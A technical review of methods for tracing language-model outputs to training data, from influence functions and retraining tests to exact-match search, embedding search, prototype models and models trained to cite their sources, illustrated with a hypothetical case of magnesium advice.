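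Chang and colleagues took the next step with TrackStar, which searched the entire training set of their 8-billion-parameter model, 160 billion tokens in all. TrackStar turns each passage z and each question q into a shorter list of numbers,

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ) / √V),

scales each list to length 1, and multiplies the two lists together to get a score. Dividing by √V stops a few weights with unusually large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection, which squeezes billions of entries into 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. R stands in for H. It also reduces the parts of the gradient that all the test questions share, such as those due to their common template, because otherwise passages that merely resembled the template ranked high.

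With this design, the software needs to process each passage only once. It stores the short lists and can compare them with any later question. The lists for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes, while uncompressed gradients at 16 gigabytes each would have needed nearly 6 million terabytes.

Scaling the lists to length 1 was essential. In versions that left out R, one training step on a top-ranked passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 1.95% on average with the scaling and 0.04% without it. Long, irrelevant passages have large gradients, so without the scaling they ranked above other passages. But the scaling discards information about size, so a TrackStar score can put passages in order but doesn't measure how much less likely the answer would be without one of them.

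Chang and colleagues also showed that small tests can overstate how well a method works. An earlier method, TRAK, scored 0.401 at finding supporting sentences among only 300 wrong candidates per question, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. TrackStar did much better, and for about half the facts, at least one of its top ten passages stated the fact. Some of its results were still noise. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", a high-ranked passage consisted mostly of the notice "Sorry, this entry is only available in", repeated with various languages.

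Work in 2026 has concentrated on reducing storage and computing time. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) stored gradients for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples of a model with 70 billion parameters. Their most compact version took 334 gigabytes and answered 1,000 questions in under four minutes, with better results than an earlier method that used five times the space. Heo and colleagues compressed gradients further by keeping only the sign of each number and a shared scale for each part of the network. With less than 16 kilobytes per example, their method reproduced the rankings from uncompressed gradients about as well as rivals that used over 100 times the storage. At that size, TrackStar's 365 million passages would fit in 6 terabytes. The *dattri-LLM* software (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can run several attribution methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using four graphics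 processors, though this was a speed test on 512 passages.

When Li and Heo tested compression on models with billions of parameters, they used fine-tuning datasets, which are far smaller than the pretraining corpus a base model learns from. Li and colleagues say that they have not yet tested their method at true pretraining scale, and that the first pass through the data still takes a lot of computation. Storage would also be a problem. At TrackStar's rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need more than 5,000 terabytes.

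### Working backwards from the output

Another approach reverses the question and asks how the training documents would be affected if the model learned from its own output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, begin with a text that the model has generated. They make two copies of the model and train each on that text for ten steps. One copy moves towards the text, so that the text becomes more likely, and the other moves away from it. They then measure the loss of both copies on every training sample. The score of a sample x is the difference between the two losses, regardless of sign:

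score(x) = |loss of x in the "towards" copy − loss of x in the "away" copy|.

This method is closely related to the influence function. A small step on the output changes the weights in proportion to the output's gradient, corrected by an approximation of H. This changes a training sample's loss by roughly the product of that correction and the two gradients, which is the earlier formula with the documents' roles swapped. Combining a step towards the output with a step away from it helps, perhaps because subtracting the two results cancels some of the errors from curvature. On Wikipedia text, with the three top-ranked samples, the combined method scored 101, compared with 83 for moving away only and 23 for moving towards only.

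Those scores come from a version of Chang and colleagues' test with one extra training step, and give the percentage change in the output's probability, up or down. The test used two small models in the style of GPT-2, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia to test facts and the other on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books to test style. The comparison included BM25 keyword search, TrackStar, and Gecko, which looks for texts with similar meaning.

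| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 215.8 |
| Bidirectional | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 355.1 |

The bidirectional method did best with ten samples, while BM25 and Gecko each scored highest in one column when only one sample counted. TrackStar barely beat random choice on Wikipedia, although Chang and colleagues had found it the best method for finding influential passages. Berdoz and colleagues left out one of TrackStar's corrections, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because Chang and colleagues lost little by dropping R altogether. Berdoz and colleagues also used much smaller models, and their test counts a fall in the output's probability as a success.

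If the sign is ignored, someone tracing the claim about magnesium could find a page debunking it ranked as high as a seller's page, because both are sensitive to the claim. The method also has to run two models over the whole training set for every output it examines. It stores no gradients, but this repeated computation makes it better suited to a few important outputs than to a chatbot that answers millions of questions.

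### Checking estimates by retraining

The strictest test of an estimate is to change the training data and retrain the model. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, tested four methods this way on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model small enough to retrain repeatedly. They fine-tuned it 400 times on different subsets of Wikipedia text. For each subset, they added up the scores of its passages to predict how well the resulting model would do on 50 test passages. They then compared the ranking of the predictions with that of the actual results, using a scale on which a perfect match scores 1.

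| Method | What it needs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The full training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved versions of the model | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC works backwards through every training step to calculate how the final result depends on the weight given to each passage. It is very accurate, but users must control the training run. Quirke and colleagues point out that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers released only the final weights, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they do themselves. TrackStar, the only method here that researchers have applied to a whole pretraining corpus, had the lowest score.

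Removing a single passage is a harder test because the effect is so small. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out one passage and keeping everything else the same. They needed high-precision arithmetic to see any difference. AdamW-influence follows the training run and accounts for how the training program adjusts the size of its steps. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC. Li and colleagues ran a similar test of methods that use only the finished model. LoRIF scored 0.397, and the main competing method scored 0.365.

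These results suggest that much of the error comes from ignoring the path of training, but following the path introduces other errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which introduced AdamW-influence, identifies the learning rate and the length of the run as the two factors that govern the error in the method's approximation. Pretraining runs are far longer than the runs in these tests, so a score of 0.845 on 512 passages is little evidence of how well the method would work on them.

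For larger models, researchers usually remove the top-ranked material all at once. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on text related to biological hazards and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised its loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. Berdoz and colleagues retrained their Gutenberg model without the samples that each method had ranked highest for four generated texts. Removing the bidirectional method's choices, which made up at most 0.6% of the training data, raised the loss on those texts the most. Four texts is a small sample, but the test measures influence directly. Such tests show that a method found some influential material, but they can't show that it found all of it, because the documents it missed stay in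 the training data whether or not the top-ranked material is removed.

Planted facts, like the ones Yu and colleagues invented, let researchers check influence estimates without retraining the model, because they know the right answer in advance. Quirke and colleagues include a generator of such facts in their software for use on models that are too expensive to retrain. But a planted fact has a few clear sources, whereas a habit of recommending supplements or a slant towards one government may come from thousands of pages that never state it, and no one has a list of those pages to compare against.

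### Whether different methods agree

The choice of method matters because different methods can rank the same documents very differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the models' internal states, or similarity between texts in meaning or shared words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on similarity of meaning.

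An easier test measured how often one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it passed 65% only between those based on meaning and those based on shared words. Even these figures may overstate how well the methods agree, because the test fits a separate prediction rule for each output, so a method that ranked every document in reverse could still predict the other method's rankings.

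The methods seem to measure different things. They disagreed in much the same way across models and tasks, which random noise alone would not explain. Keyword methods often picked out documents that shared stock instructions, while several of the others grouped documents by the kind of response they called for, such as a refusal.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods of estimating influence and report the one that supports the desired claim. A company sued over its training data might pick a method that ranks the plaintiff's articles low, while the plaintiff picks one that ranks them high, and both could describe their choice as an established technique.

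### How influence spreads over many documents

A language model might splice together a handful of training passages to produce an answer, or its answer might depend slightly on millions of them. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which summarizes a study by Grosse and colleagues, reports results between these extremes. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure because it leaves out passages that made the answer less likely.

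The influence of any one passage was small. On the study's scale, a score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, an increase of about 10%, were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight questions plotted. The models had apparently learned these answers from many passages together. The 1,000 pages with the same wrong dose are an extreme case of this, but the passages in the study were often quite different from one another.

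In the magnesium example, a list of the ten most influential pages could therefore leave out most of the influence. A total for each website or kind of site would be more informative, and readers would need it to apply a reliability rating. But adding up the pages' scores can exaggerate that total, as it does with near-duplicates, and scores like TrackStar's, which have lost their scale, give no meaningful total. It would be safer to estimate the effect of the whole group directly and, if the answer matters enough, to retrain a smaller model without that group.

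### Attribution for developers and for auditors

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge attribution by whether it leads to better decisions about pretraining data. A document that helped a model acquire an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and one that contributed little may become useful later. A ranking of past influence is therefore a poor guide to what to train on next. A developer can instead reuse a property that explains why certain documents helped. For example, if health answers improved because of pages that explain how a trial was done, the developer could look for such pages in any new collection of text.

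Matlin and colleagues propose a test that could prove them wrong. One team selects training data using properties discovered through attribution, while others use tools that need less compute, such as a classifier that rates text quality. Every team gets the same total compute, and the first team's share must also cover the attribution. If the first team's data doesn't produce better models on a new corpus, their position is wrong. The paper reports no experiments, and the test has not yet been run.

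This test is useful to a developer choosing training data, but an auditor needs to explain the behavior of an existing model. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether supplement sellers' pages caused a chatbot to recommend magnesium. A better way of choosing next year's training data would not answer that question. Attribution could lose the test to a classifier that costs less to run and still be the only way to investigate the regulator's question. It could also win while being wrong about this model because, according to the paper, a change that works doesn't confirm the explanation behind it.

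The paper's rules of evidence are more useful to the regulator than its test. They separate the claim that certain data contributed to a behaviour from the claim that changing the data would alter it. The second claim needs a controlled comparison. An attribution score is evidence for the first, provided the investigator specifies the behaviour and the change to the data it refers to. Removing documents, giving them less weight and replacing them are different changes, and an estimate of one's effect does not establish the effects of the others.

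Influence scores for whole documents can be a poor guide to which text caused an output, as in a study of toxic language by Coalson and colleagues that Matlin and colleagues use as their example. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the documents behind a small model's toxic output. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text, so an auditor relying on the ranking would have blamed many harmless documents. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of them, toxicity fell by a factor of between four and ten.

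The regulator would also have to decide what to measure. The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of a model's tendency to recommend products. Quirke and colleagues' software can instead use another model to score many replies for the behaviour, then look for the training data that raised those scores. In earlier work with this feature, Jaburi and colleagues traced a fine-tuned model's broad misbehaviour to part of its training data. Filtering out that data reduced the misbehaviour at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier for harmful text.

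In the magnesium case, the regulator could use such a target to find which kinds of site seem to matter, then have a smaller model trained with and without the sellers' pages. The result might not fully carry over to the larger model. The regulator should set the method, the target and the group of pages before anyone sees a score, so that neither side can pick a method because it gives a favourable result.

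## Finding documents that match or support an output

Searching the training text takes far less computation than estimating influence. A search can find documents that share wording with an answer or make the same claim, but it can't show whether the model would have answered differently without them.

### Searching for exact wording

OLMoTrace is a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training text of its OLMo language models. When a user turns the tool on in the institute's online chat, it highlights passages of the reply that appear word for word in the training text and lists documents containing them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues, in *OLMoTrace* (2025), describe it as the first system to do this in real time for training data of several trillion tokens. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including post-training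 data. It could work for any model whose operator has the full training text.

Reading trillions of tokens for every reply would take far too long, so the tool searches a prebuilt index called a suffix array. The array lists every position in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

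The tool first finds the longest matches between the reply and the training text. For each token in the reply, it looks up everything from that token to the end. The training text will hardly ever contain all of that, but one of the two entries next to where it would belong in the sorted index shares the longest beginning with it. One lookup therefore gives the longest match starting at that token. The tool drops matches that lie inside longer ones, run across a full stop or line break, or begin or end partway through a word.

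Many of the remaining matches are trivial, so the tool gives each one a score,

p(span) = p(w₁) × p(w₂) × … × p(wₙ),

where p(w) is the share of the training text made up by the token w. Long spans and rare words make the product small. The tool keeps the spans with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the reply, rounded up. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, but these led to less relevant documents.

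For each span it keeps, the tool fetches up to ten extracts from the training text, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans, and it also merges extracts that come from the same document. It then ranks the documents with BM25 keyword search, using the user's question and the whole reply as the query. Brighter highlights mark spans whose documents rank as more relevant.

Finding the spans and fetching the extracts took an average of 4.46 seconds in a test on 98 conversations, with replies averaging 458 tokens. The process needed no GPUs, but the index is stored on 40 terabytes of fast disks.

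Liu and colleagues also rated how relevant the documents were, from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page about heart attack symptoms would score 0, a page about cancer in general 1, a page about a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and a page about a breast cancer symptom 3. A human expert rated the documents found by an early version. The researchers then used GPT-4o as the judge, after finding a correlation of 0.73 between its ratings and the expert's. In the final version, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Only 63% of the top documents scored 2 or more. Even a document that scores 3 may not support the reply, because a page about the right symptoms can contradict what the model wrote about them.

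### A missed source and a false lead

Suppose a model writes "Magnesium tablets stop leg cramps at night, and most people notice a difference within two weeks", and that it learned this from a seller's page that reads "Take our magnesium and those night-time leg cramps will be gone. The majority of customers feel better inside a fortnight." The page makes both claims, but the longest run of words it shares with the model's sentence is "leg cramps". If "leg cramps at night" appears anywhere else in the training text, OLMoTrace will drop the shorter match and won't return the seller's page.

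The phrase "most people notice a difference within two weeks" could appear on pages about mattresses or nasal sprays, and the filter for common phrases might not remove it. If each of its eight words makes up a thousandth of the training text, its score is 10⁻²⁴. "Leg cramps at night", with only four words, would score about 10⁻¹⁶, even if "cramps" is one word in a million and "leg" one in 10,000. The tool gives priority to lower scores, so the stock phrase would rank ahead. The whole sentence is only about 20 tokens long, which leaves room for one or two spans.

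The tool would then show up to ten pages that contain the phrase. It would probably put a mattress page low in the final ranking because the page shares few other words with the reply. But a page selling turmeric for leg pain might rank near the top, even though it doesn't mention magnesium.

A claim can also be split between two matching spans. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, gives an example in which OLMoTrace searches for the wording of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One matching span ends with "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and another begins with "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada", so a document that contains only one of them might not include her birthplace. The survey presents the process as a way to identify memorised content, but a model could also produce such stock biographical phrases without having memorised any particular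 page.

Small changes of wording make sources hardest to find when the passage is long. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on extracts of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On extracts longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match and left short fragments that many other programs also contained.

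Liu and colleagues write that OLMoTrace users should not treat matching documents as causes of a reply, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. They expect documents with the same wording to be influential, but call this a heuristic. In one of their examples, OLMo correctly solves a math contest problem, and one of its calculations appears word for word in the post-training data. The model may have copied that step, but it is a standard formula for choosing 4 things out of 10, and there are few other ways to write it.

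### Finding support in different words

A search has to compare meanings to find a paraphrase, and testing such a search requires questions whose sources are known. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built such a test, FakeWiki, in *DataDignity*. They had three language models write encyclopedia-style articles about people, places, events and concepts that don't exist. They kept 3,537 articles after removing near-duplicates and those whose titles seemed to refer to something real. Each article came with five questions that had short answers in the text.

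Each article also has paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which are decoys. A decoy keeps the topic, the name and much of the wording of the original, but removes or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. A search that matches only on topic will rank decoys highly, even though they don't support the answer.

The researchers took nine openly available models, with between 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, and gave them continued pretraining on this text, which means more of the same next-token training that a base model gets. The questions were not part of it. They then asked each model the questions in five forms:

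- "clean", the plain question;
- "obfuscate", with many words swapped for unrelated ones and a key to the swaps;
- "role-play", with the question set inside a scenario;
- "noise", with irrelevant text around the question;
- "indirect", with the question rephrased so that it shares fewer words with the article or takes several steps to answer.

Each search method received the model's answer, and in some versions the original question too, and ranked the documents. The main measure was Recall@10, the percentage of answers for which at least one correct source appears in the top ten:

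Recall@10 = 100 × (answers with a correct source in the top ten) / (all answers).

A score of 50 means that half the answers had at least one correct source among their top ten documents, even if the other nine were wrong.

Li and colleagues' own method is a trained ranker. A small neural network converts the answer and each document into lists of numbers, and the ranker scores each pair by how closely the lists align. If s(r, D) is the score for answer r and document D, and D⁺ is a correct source, training minimises

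−log [exp s(r, D⁺) / (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D))],

with the sum running over wrong documents. This raises the correct source's score relative to the others, which include the decoys. The researchers trained the ranker on answers to plain questions about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

They compared it with eleven text-search methods and with SteerFuse, which combines text search with a signal from inside the model. The figures below are averages over the nine models. The text-search column uses the best of the eleven methods for each model and form of question.

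| Form of question | Best text search | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Obfuscate | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Noise | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The ranker raised the average from 37.3 to 52.2 and beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question form. A summary by Li and colleagues on Microsoft's website gives the starting average as 35.0, but that figure covers only seven text-search methods. On indirect questions, the ranker's top ten results still lacked a correct source more than 80% of the time.

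The comparison leaves out BM25, which did better than most attribution methods at finding supporting documents in earlier tests. The only word-matching method among the eleven was MinHash, which scored close to zero throughout. MinHash measures how much of the combined wording of two texts appears in both, so a short answer and a long article score very low even if the article contains every word of the answer. So its failure doesn't show that keyword search would fail. BM25 might do well when the question contains an invented name, though probably much less well on the obfuscated questions.

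The ranker also had the advantage of learning from thousands of answers with known sources, which someone auditing a commercial chatbot would rarely have. An auditor could plant invented articles and train a ranker on those, but the test doesn't show whether that ranker would then work on ordinary web pages.

Li and colleagues observe that the ranker's lead is largest on some of the bigger models and suggest that these hold more recoverable information about their sources. Their figures fit another explanation at least as well, which is that text search does worse on the bigger models' answers. Averaged over the four altered forms of question, the best text search scored 44.4 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 24.2 on one with 8 billion, while the ranker's score rose only from 49.2 to 51.1.

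FakeWiki measures support. It counts an article as the right source because the article contains the answer, and nobody retrained a model without that article to see what would change. The decoys appear to have been in the training text too, so one could have influenced an answer, for example by making the model more familiar with an invented name, and the test would still count it as wrong. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is not "a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

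### Comparing internal representations

Some methods search for documents using a model's internal representations. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. SteerFuse averages a model's representations of a document, then checks whether the average points towards the tokens of the answer. This roughly estimates whether pushing the model's internal state towards the document would make the answer more likely. But Li and colleagues found that about 96% of the gain from combining this signal with text search came from the text search.

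Internal representations were more useful to the trained ranker, especially on the obfuscated questions, where a version using only the model's representations scored more than three times as high as one using only a text comparison. The representations apparently still contain some information about the subject when the wording no longer shows it.

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs applied a similar idea to a full training corpus. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model designed to make its workings easier to inspect. Its builders divided the training text into about 11 billion passages and used a separate, smaller model to turn each one into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. To trace a reply, the system feeds it back through Steerling and averages the internal representations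 of each passage of the reply. A small network converts this average into an embedding, and the system returns the training passages with the most similar embeddings.

The compressed index takes up 808 gigabytes. To test it, the researchers searched for 1,000 passages that were already in it, and 96.8% of them appeared in the top ten results for their own search. This shows that compression did little harm to the search, but it doesn't show that the passages returned explain the model's replies.

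Madsen and colleagues call this attribution a scalable proxy for influence. They state that its scores do not come from the model's own computation and do not estimate the effect of removing a training example. Steerling also reports which human-readable concepts contributed to each token, and those figures are an exact breakdown of the model's calculation. An auditor who sees both results side by side could wrongly assume that the list of documents is equally exact.

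The search uses Steerling's internal representations, but it depends on Steerling even less than this suggests. The builders trained the small network to reproduce the embedding that the separate model gives to the same text. If the network did this perfectly, the search would return the same passages for a given sentence regardless of which model wrote it or what that model learned it from.

Embedding search can still help an auditor because it searches the entire training text by meaning. It can find the seller's paraphrase that OLMoTrace would miss, and the auditor can open the web pages it returns. If nearly all the closest passages about magnesium and cramps come from shops, that is a reason to investigate the shops. But a passage can be close in meaning to an answer without supporting it. A page arguing that magnesium does nothing for cramps may have an embedding close to that of a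 page recommending it, so someone has to read the results.

### Building the link into the model

Another design from Guide Labs, PRISM, makes the connection to training text part of how the model predicts. It represents recurring patterns in the text as learned "prototypes". For each token, the model expresses its final internal state z as a mixture of a few prototypes p_i, with weights a_i, plus a remainder r. A matrix W then converts the state into scores for every possible next token:

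Wz = Wr + Σ a_i (W p_i).

You can therefore see exactly how much each prototype added to a given word's score. Training also moves the prototypes closer to the internal representations of real text, so each one ends up near those of a group of similar passages.

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a small model trained on children's stories. The model has to continue a sentence about something broken that "can be fixed with a little". One prototype, associated with common phrases, favours "bit". Another favours "love", "care" and "creativity", and its nearest training passages are about those things. The researchers scaled the design up to 1.6 billion parameters, and its average accuracy on standard tests stayed within 2.5 percentage points of comparable ordinary models. The design works best when it is included from the start of training. The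 researchers could also add useful prototypes to a finished model, but these matched real training text much less closely.

In *PRISM*, an earlier account of the design, Ley and Adebayo (2025) imagine a medical answer that draws 60% from a prototype grounded in peer-reviewed abstracts. A patient asking about magnesium would want to know something like this. However, about 35% of the prototypes Ley and Adebayo found deal with word forms and 20% with grammar, while about 7% concern medicine and biology. One of the medical prototypes in the later paper favours words like "imaging" and "scans" after phrases about computed tomography. A journal and an advertisement for a private clinic could both contribute to this pattern. Reporting a percentage for journals would require checking where each prototype's passages came from, and many prototypes would probably have passages from a mix of sources.

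The link from a prototype to a word is exact, but its link to documents again rests on similarity. The passages nearest to a prototype may not be the ones that shaped it, and training text also affects all the layers that produce z. Ley and colleagues partly address this by calculating influence scores for the prototypes alone, holding the rest of the model fixed. With stored records of which prototypes each passage activates, their calculation ran 470 times faster than EK-FAC, the influence method used by Grosse and colleagues.

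PRISM's rankings overlapped substantially with those from EK-FAC. Ley and colleagues treat EK-FAC as a reference and not as the truth, which is sensible because it predicted the results of real retraining poorly in Quirke and colleagues' test. Their comparison also used only five prompts and a small model, with 124 million parameters. PRISM's accuracy as a measure of influence is therefore not well established, although its speed is.

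### When the answer is false

Suppose a chatbot gives a dose of magnesium ten times too high, and a search finds 40 training pages with the same dose. The developer now knows that the training text contained the error and has 40 pages to correct or remove, but those pages may not have caused the answer. The model might have given the same dose without them, by misplacing a decimal point or confusing two units. Such possibilities are worth taking seriously because Chang and colleagues found a passage that was both influential and supportive for fewer than a third of their model's wrong answers.

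A match can also make a false answer look better supported than it is. Liu and colleagues suggest using OLMoTrace to check facts, such as OLMo's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlights the words and lists documents that contain them. It would do the same for the wrong dose, and a hurried reader could mistake ten copies of the same error for independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues advise reading the surrounding text and checking the web address, because some of the pages are unreliable.

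Some false answers have no source because the model made them up. OLMoTrace may then find no match for the claim, which rules out copied wording but not a paraphrase. The trained ranker and Steerling's search would still return the closest documents they could find, even if those were poor matches. FakeWiki doesn't test for this problem, since every question in it has an article containing the answer. Li and colleagues list calibrated confidence scores as future work. These would show how likely a listed source is to be right. Without them, a developer looking into an invented dose could waste time on ten irrelevant pages.

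If the pages do state the wrong dose, the developer at least knows which documents to leave out in a retraining test.

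## Training models to name their own sources

The methods so far start from a finished answer and look for the documents behind it. A developer can also label the training text with its sources and train the model to give a label along with its answer. Pang and colleagues put these approaches in separate families because the first infers sources afterwards and the second builds traceability into the model. In the magnesium example, every page in the training text might carry a tag naming the shop, forum or journal that published it, and the chatbot would end its reply about cramps with one of those tags.

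Because a model predicts text in order, a tag at the top of a page trains it to predict text typical of that source, while a tag at the bottom trains it to predict the source from the text. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed both positions in *Source Prompt*, aiming to improve performance on language tasks rather than to produce citations. They thought that mixing very different collections of text could limit a model's performance, so they labelled passages with the name of their collection, such as "News". For text of unknown origin, they let the model choose the closest label. It can do this even for text that was in none of its training collections, so the label is an estimate of the plausible source, like the result of the Bayes calculation.

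### Naming a document

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues appear to have been the first to train a model to cite the documents it learned from, in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document gave simple facts about two to four people, such as where Lora Johnston works and when Isaiah Brown was born, and each fact appeared in only one document. The document's identifier joined the first three letters of the people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

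The researchers took TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, and continued its training on all the documents with their identifiers. Then came instruction tuning, which is training on example questions and answers. The examples covered half of the documents, and in each one the identifier followed the answer. For a question z, an answer r and an identifier c, this stage maximises

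log P(r | z) + log P(c | r, z).

The first term rewards the right answer, and the second rewards the right identifier given that answer. The researchers could supply c because they knew which document contained the fact. The formula does not measure whether that document made the model more likely to give that answer.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the model on the other half of the documents, which it had trained on but never practised citing. Software restricted it to identifiers that existed. When an identifier followed every sentence in the training documents, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. A single identifier at the beginning or end of each document worked badly. The researchers suspect that the model linked that identifier to the document as a whole, whereas a question concerns one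 fact. A single identifier at the end did work if the model recited the rest of the document before giving it, but this makes every reply longer.

For its citations to improve, the model also had to be trained on several versions of each document, which Khalifa and colleagues made by shuffling the sentences without rewording them. Copying individual facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations, probably because each copy of a fact then appeared with a different identifier.

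Training on identifiers made the model worse at ordinary English. The researchers tracked its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose even without identifiers, because the artificial biographies don't resemble normal prose. It rose most when an identifier followed every sentence, which also made the training text about 80% longer. The version that recited the document raised perplexity less.

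### Citing real documents

Real documents are longer and state facts in less regular ways. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents written after the models' original training, with titles as identifiers. Putting an identifier after every fact, which had worked on the biographies, failed on these documents. A model with 7 billion parameters cited the right document only 2.5% of the time, both for the scientific papers and for the fictional documents.

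Huang and colleagues therefore had other language models write practice material, about seven times as much text as the documents contained. The material was made up of questions that named a document and asked about its contents, and answers that drew on several documents and cited each one. After training on both, the model cited the right document 32.6% of the time for the scientific papers and 24.4% for the fictional documents. These scores may be slightly low, because a cited paper can support an answer without being the one marked correct, but most of the citations were still wrong.

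Paraphrasing the facts without practice in citing helped, but less than the full method, and repeating the documents didn't help at all. In a separate test on the fictional documents, extra repetition let the model match 74.6% of complete documents to their titles, up from 27.0%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. The full method scored 95.2% and 54.2% on those tasks. A model can therefore memorise which title goes with which text and still be unable to use this when it answers a question.

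Training reduced language quality by varying amounts. After training on the fictional documents alone, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.7 to 32.2 without titles and to 54.3 with a title at the end of each passage. When the practice material was included, it rose only to 26.5. Most of the damage seems to have come from training on a narrow set of documents. A developer might avoid this by tagging a full training set from the start.

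Huang and colleagues see these citations as a fallback for when a search fails. Their model answered 31.9% of the questions about the fictional documents correctly using only its weights. A system that relied on retrieved pages answered 62.2% correctly with a good search method and 19.8% with a poor one.

### Naming a dataset

A developer who finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice will usually audit, reweight or remove a whole dataset. To trace such faults, *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to name the dataset behind an answer. It uses an existing Llama model and an existing Qwen model, each with 8 billion parameters. The models first learn from four datasets, covering fictional authors, medical consultations, common misconceptions and unsafe requests. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for good answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous science.

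Each dataset has a tag, which is a single new token, and each training example appears in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. In the other, a special marker comes before the question and the dataset's tag comes after the answer. The training program minimises

L = L_ordinary + β L_debug,

where L_debug is the loss on the tagged form and β sets how much it counts. This added term is the auxiliary objective. Once training is over, a developer can put the marker in front of any question to make the model report a tag. Users who don't enter the marker see only the answer.

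Mo and colleagues tested the finished models on questions they had held back from training. On average, the Llama model gave the right tag 95.9% of the time and the Qwen model 95.7%. Both averaged about 95% on the four datasets from the first stage, so the later training had not erased the earlier tags. Both also got every tag right for the dataset from the second stage, but that result is less impressive because it was the only dataset made up of multiple-choice questions. The lowest score was 84.8%, for the Llama model on common misconceptions.

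The same interface lets a developer block a dataset without retraining. The researchers added training examples in which a tag comes before the question. The correct response is a refusal if the tag matches the question's dataset, and the usual answer otherwise. The trained models refused nearly every question from a blocked dataset and hardly any from the others. However, the model has learned to refuse questions that resemble the blocked dataset, and it keeps what it learned from that data. A false claim from a blocked set of sellers' pages could therefore still appear in the answer to a question that looks like a medical consultation.

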